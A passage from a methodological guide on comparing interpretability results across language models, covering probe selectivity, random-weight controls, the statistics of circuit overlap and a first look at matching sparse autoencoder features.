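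The ranking can also change with the size of the training set. Model A's probe may do better than model B's with 100 examples and worse with 10,000, if A has a crude version of the property in one direction and B has a precise version spread over many. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) summarises earlier work showing that a sufficiently expressive probe recovers any property that can be computed from the input. With enough data and capacity, the difference between two models may therefore disappear. A probe comparison measures how easily a certain kind of probe can extract the property from a certain amount of data, so any claim based on it should specify both the kind of probe and the amount of data.

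#### Choosing the layer

Researchers usually probe many layers and report the best. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes on every second layer of four language models to distinguish correct from incorrect medical answers. Typically, the confidence intervals of eight layers overlapped with the best layer's. Data like these would give little support to a claim that one model represents correctness in layer 14 and another in layer 20.

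If the researcher uses the test items to pick the layer, the reported score is also too high. If ten layers had the same true accuracy and independent errors, the best-scoring layer would on average score about 1.5 standard errors above that accuracy. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but it may differ between two models with different numbers of layers.

Mishra and colleagues chose the layer that scored best on held-out questions from one medical exam, then used the same layer on two other collections of questions. The score fell by 0.12 on one collection and 0.21 on the other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Choosing the layer this way inflated the original score but not the other two, which probably explains only a small part of each drop. A difference between two models on one exam may therefore not hold on another.

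### Properties readable from the input

A probe can score well on a property that is obvious from the text. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan compared their probes with a baseline that used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length. They measured agreement with the official proficiency levels by a weighted kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes averaged 0.587 and the baseline about 0.45. On essay collections left out of training, the probes averaged 0.379 and the baseline about 0.34, so three simple length measures did nearly as well there as the models' activations. The best-scoring model also changed irregularly from layer to layer, and Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan concluded that they couldn't say which model represented proficiency best.

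Simple counts aren't enough as a baseline when the property depends on what a prompt means. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, trained a linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B to predict, before the model had generated anything, which of two ways it would respond. The accuracy was 0.87. On its own, that figure doesn't show whether the probe reads something about Llama's decision or only about the prompt, since some prompts invite one response more than the other. (Jalal-Kamali also changed the behaviour by adding the probe's direction to the activations, which is a different kind of evidence.)

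A prompt-only control is one way to separate the two. The researcher gives the same prompts to a small, unrelated model and trains a probe on its activations to predict what the large model did. The small model has no access to the large model's internal state, so its probe can only use the prompt. If that probe reached 0.85, a score of 0.87 from a probe on the large model would be very little evidence about the large model in particular. A wide gap would be more interesting, though the large model might just represent the prompt in more detail. To compare two large models, the researcher can use the same small model as the control for both and train a separate probe to predict each one's behaviour.

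### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure how much a probe can learn without help from the model. A control task keeps the inputs and the set of labels but assigns the labels at random. For parts of speech, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears, so "run" might always count as an adverb. Nothing in the model's training corresponds to these tags, so a probe can only predict them by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

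$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Here is an invented comparison:

| | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% | 80% | 12 points |
| Model B | 90% | 65% | 25 points |

Model A's probe is two points more accurate, but it is also much better at memorising, so its lead is weak evidence that A represents parts of speech better than B. It would be just as wrong to conclude that B represents them better, because A's probe may not have used its extra capacity to memorise. A fairer test would be to shrink or regularise A's probe until both probes score about the same on the control task, then compare their accuracy on the part-of-speech task.

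A control task with random labels doesn't rule out that a probe relies on surface cues in the input. A proficiency probe that relied entirely on essay length would score badly on random labels and so look highly selective. Braun therefore requires two controls, one with random labels and one with the strongest classifier a researcher can build from surface differences in the text.

Subtracting a control adds the control's error, so a comparison of two selectivities includes the errors of four estimated accuracies. Braun used probes to look for signs that language models had seen a benchmark's questions during training, and corrected the results with a baseline estimated from the data. One result had a p-value of 0.0075. But when Braun re-estimated the correction on different random splits, it varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the distribution used for the test. Including that variation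 raised the p-value to 0.0745.

The fitted probe is another source of error, because different training examples would have produced a different probe. In Braun's simulations, a bootstrap that resampled items but kept the fitted probe gave false positives up to 9% of the time. A permutation test that refitted the probe for every shuffle of the labels gave them 2% of the time. Researchers comparing two models should therefore retrain the probes and repeat the control tasks for each resample.

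### The random-weights test

A control task changes the labels, whereas the test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* changes the model:

1. Train a probe on one layer of the trained network and record its accuracy on held-out examples.
2. Make a copy of the network with new random weights.
3. Train a new probe on the same layer of the copy, using the same examples and labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for many copies.
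5. Count how many copies match or beat the trained network, and turn the count into a p-value with the add-one formula.

The current version of the paper uses 100 random copies of BERT. To test for sentiment, it averages the token vectors in each layer for 1,000 film-review sentences, then repeatedly trains a linear probe on nine tenths of the sentences and tests it on the rest. No layer of BERT is distinguishable from the random copies on this test.

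A probe can detect sentiment even in a network with random weights, because the network still gives different words different vectors. The average vector for a sentence therefore contains traces of its words, and a probe trained on labelled sentences can learn that "dreadful" goes with bad reviews. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its lead over the random copies grows steadily in the later layers, and a larger sample or a different way of combining the tokens might show a significant difference.

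For parts of speech, only the middle layers pass, based on 500 sentences and one probe per layer. According to the paper, this doesn't show that the other layers lack the information, since much of it is already available in the word embeddings.

In the test on the locations of places named in text, the random copies of Pythia keep the trained embeddings. A probe on these embeddings explains about 45% of the variation in location ($R^2 \approx 0.45$), and random layers reduce this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers do only slightly better than the random ones, yet the difference reaches about 25 standard deviations by the end of the network. The random copies presumably vary little because they share the same embeddings, so even a small improvement would equal many standard deviations. Researchers should report the gain in $R^2$ as well as its significance.

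#### Correcting for the number of layers

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. BERT has 12 layers, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/12, or 0.0042, and no layer could pass it, however good its probe. Using 100 copies lowers the minimum only to 1/101, or 0.0099, and no layer can pass with fewer than 239 copies.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less demanding. With 100 copies, it can report layers if at least three reach the minimum p-value, but with 20 copies all 12 must reach it. Comparing only the largest standardised value, as described earlier for features, also works for layers, and 20 copies are just enough because it is a single test. Correction doesn't affect the sentiment result, since no layer passes even without it, but it matters for the claim that particular layers carry parts of speech.

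#### Using the test on two models

Passing the test doesn't show which of two models learned more, because architectures can differ in their scores before training. Suppose the probe scores 90% on model A and 88% on model B, but random copies of A average 84% and random copies of B average 74%. Training therefore added 6 points to A's score and 14 to B's, although A's is still higher. These gains aren't perfectly comparable, because a point is harder to gain near 100%, but they measure learning better than the raw scores do.

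### A worked example: Qwen3 before and after instruction tuning

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, studied sentences such as "John told Mary to leave", where Mary is to leave, and "John promised Mary to leave", where John is. They trained linear probes to pick the right person from a model's activations. Among their models were two versions of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, from before and after instruction tuning (further training to follow requests). They selected the best layer and combination of word positions by the average over three probe seeds. The number of items in brackets follows from the scores:

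| Probe seed | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1729 | 0.938 (45 of 48) | 0.833 (40 of 48) |
| 2718 | 0.938 (45) | 0.812 (39) |
| 3141 | 0.896 (43) | 0.896 (43) |
| Mean | 0.924 | 0.847 |

There is only weak evidence that instruction tuning removed some grammatical information. Lu and colleagues used just 48 items, 16 each in English, Chinese and German. For each item, they trained a probe on the other 47 and tested it on that item. The average accuracy gap of 0.076 between the two models amounts to fewer than four items, and there is no gap with one of the seeds.

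#### The error from sampling items

The standard error of an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent items is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. This gives 0.038 for the base model and 0.052 for the tuned one. If the two models had answered separate sets of items, the standard error of the gap would be

$$\sqrt{0.038^2 + 0.052^2} \approx 0.064$$

and the 95% interval would run from −0.05 to 0.20.

Both models answered the same items, so an item-by-item comparison is more precise. McNemar's test uses only the items that exactly one model got right, and checks whether they favour one model more than a coin toss would. The table doesn't show which items each model missed, but it limits the possible p-values. With seed 1729, the base model missed three items and the tuned model eight. If the eight include the three, these items split 5–0 and the p-value is $2/2^5 = 0.0625$. If the models missed entirely different items,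 the split is 8–3 and the p-value is 0.23. With seed 2718 the p-value is between 0.03 and 0.15, and with seed 3141 it is 1.

Even these p-values are probably too small, because the items come in 16 groups of translations and so aren't independent. When Lu and colleagues resampled whole groups, the 95% intervals for individual results were 0.23 to 0.42 wide, at least three times the gap.

#### Probe seeds are not model seeds

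The three seeds change only the probe's starting weights. With 47 training items and more than a thousand inputs, many linear probes fit the training data perfectly, and the starting weights affect which one training reaches. The scores' standard deviations over seeds, 0.020 and 0.035, measure only that effect.

With a thousand probe seeds, we could estimate each model's average on these 48 items almost exactly. The gap between the averages could then have a tiny p-value, even though a different 48 items might reverse it. The probes also all use the same two checkpoints, so they can't show how much the score would change if Qwen's developers repeated the pre-training or the instruction tuning. At most, the results could support a claim about these two networks.

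Other pairs of models are more informative about instruction tuning in general. Lu and colleagues report the best probe score before and after it for five pairs:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.938 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.986 | 0.958 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.812 | 0.625 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.958 | 0.750 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.604 | 0.667 |

The score fell in four pairs and rose in one. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen 37.5% of the time. Some of the falls are large, but five pairs from three developers are too few to show that instruction tuning usually lowers the score.

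#### What the probes learned

In these sentences the verb alone determines the answer. A probe that recognises "promised" can pick John without any information about how the people in the sentence relate to the action. To test for this, Lu and colleagues left out all the items with a given verb, trained the probe on the rest and tested it on the missing verb. These are the average scores on the 24 items of the "promised" type, using the activations at the second person's name and at the action ("leave"):

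| Model | One item left out | Whole verb left out |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B base | 0.917 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-0.6B instruction-tuned | 0.903 | 0.472 |
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 0.917 | 0.250 |
| Qwen3-14B instruction-tuned | 0.986 | 0.972 |

Both small Qwen models' scores fell to about 0.5, which is chance. For this half of the items, the original scores mostly reflect how well the probes learned individual verbs, so even a reliable gap between the two models would not have reflected a difference in how well they represent the grammar.

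The control also widened the gap between the small base model and the 14-billion-parameter model, from 0.07 with one item left out to 0.47 with the whole verb left out. Part of that increase may come from German, which has only one verb of the "promised" type in the data. When that verb is left out, every German sentence in the training set has the other answer, so a probe could learn to give that answer for all German sentences and get all eight German test items wrong. The large model's probe avoided this, which is good evidence that the model's activations contain something more general than a list of verbs. It doesn't show that size is the reason, because the large model's vectors are also wider, and there is only one model of that size.

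### When researchers report the best of many probes

Probe seeds cause a different problem when researchers train many probes and keep the best. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each probe design, they trained probes from 100 seeds, kept the one with the lowest error on validation data, and reported its error on separate test data. Compared with using a seed with middling validation error, this lowered the test error by 0.008 on average, but only 0.003 for the median design. The choice of design mattered more. With middling seeds, the best design had an error of 0.025, compared with 0.064 for a simple linear probe.

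Keeping the best seed is legitimate because the test data weren't used to choose it. But if one model gets the best of 100 probes and the other gets a single probe, the comparison favours the first model. The probes for both models need to be trained with the same number of seeds and selected by the same rule.

The usual bootstrap doesn't work well for a probe selected as the best of many. If a researcher draws 100 seeds with replacement from the original 100, the seed with the lowest validation error is among them 63% of the time and is selected again, so the interval is far too narrow. Kramár and colleagues instead fit a smooth distribution to the pairs of validation and test errors. They draw 100 new pairs from it, select the pair with the lowest validation error and record its test error. They repeat this 20,000 times and use the middle 95% of the results as the error bar, which estimates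 how much the reported test error would vary if they trained another 100 probes and again kept the best.

They also used resampling to compare probe designs. Their chosen design beat a standard attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, in more than 99.6% of resamples. It beat a design found by automated search in 51% of resamples, which is effectively a tie.

These figures treat the test prompts as fixed. The error bars for language models that Kramár and colleagues used as classifiers include only the uncertainty from the test prompts, so the two kinds of bar aren't comparable, even on the same chart. Some of the test sets seem to be small. The error rates on harmless multi-turn conversations about security are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests 61 conversations. A rate of 11.5%, or 7 out of 61, has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. That set has little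 weight in the overall score. Still, a design that wins in 99.6% of resamples would very probably win again on the same prompts but could lose on new ones.

To compare two models by their best probes, a researcher can repeatedly resample the test items, using the same resample for both models and reselecting each model's probe seeds every time. The resulting interval covers error from both the sampling of test items and the selection of seeds, but it applies only to those two networks. A claim about training recipes requires repeating the whole procedure, including the selection, on several training runs of each recipe. Each run contributes one score to the comparison, however many probes it took to get it.

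## Comparing circuits found in two models

A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model never uses. Circuit researchers try to avoid this problem by changing parts of the network and recording what happens to the output. The circuit they find still depends on which inputs they used, how they changed each part and how many parts they kept, so two circuits can differ even when both come from the same model.

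### How researchers estimate a circuit

The main components of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, are attention heads and MLP blocks (small feed-forward networks). An edge connects one component's output to another's input. GPT-2 small, an early language model that circuit researchers often study, has 32,491 edges.

A common test task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". A researcher finds the circuit for this behaviour as follows:

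1. Pair each clean prompt with a corrupted one in which another name replaces the second "John", so that the prompt no longer favours "Mary" over "John".
2. Run the model on the clean prompt but patch one edge, which means replacing the signal it carries with the signal from the corrupted prompt.
3. Record the change in some measure of the behaviour, such as the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".
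4. Average the change over all prompt pairs to get the edge's importance.
5. Repeat for every edge and keep those with the largest importance, positive or negative.

If $M$ is the measure of behaviour, $x_i$ a clean prompt, $x'_i$ its corrupted version and $a_e$ the signal on edge $e$, the importance score is

$$s(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[M(x_i) - M\bigl(x_i \text{ with } a_e(x'_i) \text{ in place of } a_e(x_i)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

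Exact patching takes a separate run for every edge and prompt. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much faster because it estimates the effects of all the edges at once by multiplying the change in each signal by the gradient of $M$ with respect to that signal. A more accurate version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts, much as integrated gradients does.

An edge can matter a lot for one prompt and hardly at all for another. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean, measures this spread. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Peyrard and Portet, 2025) reports typical values of about 0.5 for exact scores in GPT-2 small and above 1 for EAP's estimates. Averaging over $n$ prompts divides the relative error by $\sqrt{n}$, so 100 prompts leave an error of about 5% in an exact score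 and at least 10% in an EAP score.

The last step, keeping only the top edges, can turn errors of this size into different circuits. Suppose six edges score 0.90, 0.52, 0.31, 0.30, 0.29 and 0.05 on one batch of prompts, and 0.88, 0.50, 0.29, 0.31, 0.30 and 0.06 on another. No edge's score differs by more than 0.02 between batches, but the top four edges are the first four in one batch and the first, second, fourth and fifth in the other. The two circuits share three of the five edges that appear in either, a Jaccard index of 0.6. The software may then remove edges that no longer connect to both the input and the output, so losing one edge can remove others.

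### How much one model's circuit varies

Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on three tasks: IOI, subject–verb agreement, and Greater-Than, in which the model completes a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of that Llama model. For each, they repeated the search on 100 bootstrap resamples of the prompts, on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. These are the mean Jaccard indices between circuits from the same model:

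| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
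| **Mean** | **0.561** | **0.790** | **0.799** |

The paraphrase mean covers only five of the eight rows. For those five, the bootstrap mean is 0.43 and the mean for new datasets is 0.75.

A Jaccard index of 0.56 means that two circuits of 100 edges share 72, and each has 28 that the other lacks. If two estimates of the same model's circuit overlap no more than this, for each model, then an overlap of 0.56 between the models is no evidence that they differ. A researcher who didn't check this could easily describe 28 edges as "unique to model A" and offer a theory of what they do, when two estimates of model A's own circuit would differ by just as many.

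#### Why the bootstrap gives less overlap

The repeated prompts in each bootstrap resample shouldn't by themselves lower the overlap from 0.79 to 0.56. For an average over $n$ prompts, resampling produces almost the same variance as drawing $n$ new prompts, which is why the bootstrap works.

The circuits' error rates suggest that something else differed. On IOI, the Llama circuits from bootstrap resamples gave a different prediction from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. Méloux and colleagues took their IOI dataset from one earlier paper and the generator for new prompts from another, so the prompts may have differed. Different prompts can't be the whole explanation, because on Greater-Than the error rates were similar (21% and 24%) and the overlap still fell from 0.74 to 0.42. If the new datasets were larger than the resampled one, their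 scores would have been more precise, which could explain the rest.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is very sensitive to which prompts are sampled. The results support this, but the gap between the columns doesn't measure a weakness specific to bootstrapping. When a task has a prompt generator, researchers can estimate the noise floor more directly by generating new datasets of the size used in the comparison.

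#### Changes in settings

Changing the method can alter the circuit far more. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of scoring method, averaging rule and type of patch, then compared each resulting circuit with the median circuit. The lowest overlaps were 0.086 on Greater-Than and 0.071 on IOI.

These circuits were tiny. The IOI figure comes from circuits of nine and six edges that share one, and the Greater-Than figure from circuits of 10 and 28 edges that share three. The Greater-Than index could not have exceeded 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one. The IOI circuits also disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so none of them was a good explanation. Still, two teams that use different settings could report almost entirely different circuits for the same model.

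#### The 0.8 guideline

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable when its mean Jaccard index is at least 0.8. At that level, two 100-edge circuits share about 89 edges. Only one of the eight rows in the table reaches 0.8 under the bootstrap, while four do with new datasets.

The threshold is easier to reach at some levels of detail than at others. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) repeated circuit discovery with five seeds in the protein model ESM-3. Of the attention heads that appeared in any of the five circuits, 83% appeared in at least four, but only 36% of neurons did. The search method matters too. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports a mean overlap of 0.97 across 40 seeds for image classifiers, although those seeds changed the procedure's random choices, not the data.

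An overlap of 0.8 within each model is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that two models' circuits differ. If the overlap is 0.5 within each model and 0.1 between them, their circuits probably differ. If it is 0.85 both within and between the models, the circuits are stable and there is no sign of a difference.

### Three kinds of variance

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that circuit variance has three sources with different remedies.

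Resampling variance comes from using a new batch of prompts of the same kind, and part of it may be the scoring method's fault. Let $a^k$ be an edge's signal at step $k$ of $K$ between the corrupted and clean prompts, and $g_k$ the output's sensitivity to that signal. EAP-IG and the new method, CEAP, calculate

$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a^K-a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a^{k+1}-a^k)$$

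EAP-IG assumes that an edge's signal moves by the same amount at every step. Suppose the signal moves by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, and the output responds fully to the first and last moves but not to the middle one. The edge's true effect is 2/3. CEAP gives 2/3, but EAP-IG gives 1.11 because it spreads the large middle move over the steps where the output responds. Both methods give a score of 1 to a second edge with steady movement and a true effect of 1, so EAP-IG would rank the two edges in the wrong order.

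Wu and colleagues drew four subsets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and found a circuit on each subset with each method. Across four GPT-2 and Pythia models, CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other more than EAP-IG's did, or about as much. This overlap is the evidence that CEAP reduces variance. They also prove that CEAP ranks edges correctly when the edges' effects simply add up, but a correct ranking on average doesn't guarantee less variation between samples. CEAP's circuits didn't consistently reproduce the model's behaviour better than EAP-IG's.

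Rephrasing variance comes from changing a prompt's wording. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. The circuits for one pair of prompts had 712 and 754 edges but shared only about 164. Using the first prompt's circuit on the second pushed the model towards singular verbs when it should have favoured plural ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that different templates activate different circuits and that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task.

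Paraphrasing seemed to change circuits much less in the Méloux results, where overlap averaged 0.80. Those circuits were averages over whole datasets, which can hide differences between individual prompts, and the paraphrases may also have changed the sentence structure less. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) adds evidence for Wu and colleagues' view. Circuits for variants of one task had average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66, and some failed when applied to another variant. In a Qwen model, one transferred circuit recovered 39% of the behaviour, compared with 93% for the variant's own circuit, a larger gap than resampling noise could explain.

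Sample-wise variance concerns how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on individual prompts, and doesn't involve different edges. Let $Q$ be the change in the measure of behaviour between the corrupted and clean prompts. Unfaithfulness is

$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|$$

If the model's change is 0.80 on one prompt and the circuit's is 0.70, $U$ is 0.125. If they are 0.01 and 0.03 on another prompt, $U$ is 2, although the circuit is only 0.02 off. Wu and colleagues therefore call this variance largely benign. It can still distort a comparison of two models, because the model with more near-zero changes will seem to have a worse circuit. Summing the changes over prompts before dividing mostly avoids this. For these two prompts, it gives an unfaithfulness of 0.10, whereas averaging the two values of $U$ gives 1.06.

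### Different edges, same computation

Some reproducible structural differences don't reflect different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a copying task in which the model should produce "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, ranging from rarer to very common words, plus a control that mixed all four. Three searches per condition for each model produced 75 circuits.

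The circuits differed between bands, and those for rarer words were larger, but further tests didn't show that the models handled rare words in a special way. Edges found in only one band also helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the core of edges that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands didn't reveal different computations either. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this apparent difference phantom specialization. When a network has redundant routes, a small change in the inputs can alter which one the search selects. The tiny network with nodes A and B had the same problem.

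A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests could have found a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow two rules, with one cue for copying from the prompt and another for answering from memory. Disabling components directly confirmed that six networks used different parts for the two rules, and the same analysis detected both the structural and the functional difference. On the copying task, the analysis had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. It could still have missed specialisation within a single component.

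The way researchers run a circuit can hide these differences. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component that starts a selected edge. In the copying experiments, this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. Two circuits may both seem to work well when run this way because each run includes many edges that aren't in the published circuit.

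### Testing a single circuit

Before comparing two circuits, a researcher should check that each one explains its own model. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, introduced three strict tests for this:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit alone should outperform the full model on about half the inputs, and the full model should outperform the circuit on the other half. Shi and colleagues allow anything from 40% to 60%.
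- **Independence:** with the circuit disabled, the rest of the network's performance should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance on the same inputs.
- **Minimality:** every edge should matter. To find out how much an irrelevant edge changes the result, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit and remove one of its new edges, repeating this thousands of times. Each real edge should have a larger effect than 90% of these, after a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges tested.

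They applied the tests to four circuits that researchers had found in trained models and two that they knew to be correct because a compiler had written them into the network:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (repeating an earlier sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (completing Python documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
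| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test counts wins and ignores their size, so a circuit that is slightly worse on every input fails. The null hypothesis in the equivalence and independence tests is that the circuit has the desired property, so a bad circuit may pass because the dataset is too small to give the test enough power. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the tests miss a bad circuit.

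They also propose two more flexible tests that use random circuits as a reference. A circuit is sufficient if it reproduces the model's behaviour better than at least 90% of random circuits. With 100 random circuits and a 5% significance level, it has to beat 96 of them. A circuit is partially necessary if disabling it does more damage than disabling random circuits. All four discovered circuits passed this second test against random circuits from the rest of the network, but the docstring circuit failed when the random circuits could include its own edges.

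The minimality results matter most for comparisons. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges, and a fifth of the IOI circuit's, with little loss. Suppose two models have 100-edge circuits in which the same 50 edges produce the behavior and the other 50 are arbitrary. If the arbitrary edges don't overlap, the Jaccard index is 50/150, or 0.33, even though the edges that produce the behavior are identical.

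### Random components as controls

Disabling almost any part of a network can affect its behaviour, so the effect of removing a circuit needs to be compared with the effect of removing other parts of the same size. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the 20 highest-ranked edges from GPT-2 reduced accuracy to 0.019 on a task about living and non-living things. Of 100 random sets of 20 edges drawn from those ranked 21st to 200th, even the most damaging left accuracy at 0.932 when removed. This is a demanding control because those edges also ranked highly.

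Some circuits do no better than random sets of heads. *Beyond Patching* (2026) identified nine heads in Pythia-160M that seemed to be general-purpose and had a positive effect on two tasks involving gendered words, but random sets of nine heads had effects at least as large.

The control also has to come from the same layers, because some layers matter more than others. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a small language model six times with different seeds, and each model learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text. In the model from seed 42, removing four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from 0.843 to 0.151, while removing four other heads in that layer left it at 0.847. In the other five models, the method selected heads only in the last three of the eight layers. A researcher who trained one model with each of two recipes could have mistaken such a difference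 between seeds for an effect of the recipe.

Xu also removed heads from the model trained with seed 271 that had the same numbers as those selected in the seed 42 model. Accuracy fell from 0.526 to 0.251, about as far as when Xu removed the seed 271 model's own selected heads. Xu concludes that the two models share the first-layer heads. But the random control for seed 271 removed heads only from the last two layers. Without a control that removes random first-layer heads, it isn't clear whether removing any four heads from that layer would lower accuracy by a similar amount as removing those four.

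Swapping two heads within a layer, together with their weights, leaves a transformer's output unchanged, so "head 3 of layer 0" has no common meaning in separately trained models. Two identical mechanisms in such models could have an edge overlap close to chance. Comparing edge by edge makes sense for a base model and its fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's numbered heads. For other pairs, the researcher has to match heads by what they do, or compare something coarser, such as the layers involved.

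A high overlap can also be misleading. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits for different tasks in the same Gemma-2 model had Jaccard indices of 0.62 to 1.00 at the level of whole components, with identical circuits for IOI and Boolean logic. Two models might therefore share most of their IOI circuits only because both circuits consist of components that every task needs. Comparing each IOI circuit with one for an unrelated task would show whether this is the case.

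### A procedure for two models

For two models whose edges can be matched, such as a base model and its instruction-tuned version, a comparison could go as follows.

1. **Match the task.** Use the same prompt templates, corrupted prompts, measure of behaviour and search settings, and check that both models can do the task. Adding a chat format for the tuned model only would change the template as well as the model.
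2. **Match the sparsity.** For models with the same architecture, keep the same number of edges and repeat the comparison at several sizes. Random circuits that each contain a fraction $f$ of the edges have a Jaccard index of about $f/(2-f)$. This is 0.05 when $f$ is 10% but 0.33 when it is 50%, so large circuits overlap more by chance.
3. **Measure within-model overlap first.** Divide the prompts into eight separate subsets, four for each model. Find a circuit on each subset and average the overlap between circuits from the same model.
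4. **Check each circuit against random components.** Disable at least 100 random sets with the same number of components in each layer, and also disable the circuit for an unrelated task.
5. **Measure cross-model overlap.** Compare every circuit from one model with every circuit from the other. Using different prompts for the two models matters here, because shared prompts could make their circuits look more alike than two estimates from one model.
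6. **Test the gap.** Subtract cross-model overlap from within-model overlap, then run the same permutation test as for attributions, reassigning the model labels. With four circuits per model, the smallest possible p-value is 0.029.

Circuits found with new Greater-Than datasets had a within-model overlap of 0.74 for the Llama base model and 0.51 for the tuned version, an average of 0.63. A cross-model overlap of 0.60 would therefore be little evidence of a difference, whereas 0.20 would be hard to attribute to the choice of prompts. As with attributions, the test can also reject the null hypothesis because one model's circuits are less stable than the other's, so the researcher should report both within-model overlaps separately.

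Matching sparsity is harder when the architectures differ. Pythia-410M has 80,581 edges in the graph that Bayat Makou and colleagues used, but the larger Pythia-1B has 10,009 because it has fewer layers and heads. A 500-edge circuit would therefore contain 0.6% of the edges in Pythia-410M and 5% of those in Pythia-1B. It may be better to enlarge both circuits until each reproduces the same share of its own model's behaviour.

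Circuits matched on behaviour can differ in size even when their edges correspond, and the size difference limits how high the Jaccard index can be. If a 50-edge circuit lies entirely within a 100-edge one, the index is only 0.5. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) therefore also reports containment, the share of the smaller circuit that lies within the larger one. For IOI circuits from different seeds, the median Jaccard index was 0.53 and the median containment was 0.93, so the circuits were mostly nested.

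To support a claim about training recipes, a researcher again needs several training runs of each recipe, and would have to compare the resulting models' circuits by role or layer instead of edge by edge.

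## Comparing learned features across models

Unlike the heads and edges in a circuit, the features in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are not parts of the model itself. Retraining the SAE on the same activations produces a different set of features. If a feature from model A has no counterpart in model B, the cause may be a difference between the SAEs rather than between the models.

### Matching two dictionaries

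An SAE rewrites an activation vector $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_j z_j(x)\, d_j$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, $z_j(x)$ is the activation of feature $j$, and $d_j$ is the feature's decoder direction. Each feature also has an encoder direction, which determines how strongly an input activates it.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched the features of two SAEs as follows:

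1. Compute the cosine similarity between every decoder direction in one SAE and every decoder direction in the other. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.
2. Pair each feature with exactly one feature in the other SAE so that the average similarity is as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm does this efficiently.
3. Repeat both steps with the encoder directions.
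4. Count a feature as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings and both similarities are at least 0.7.

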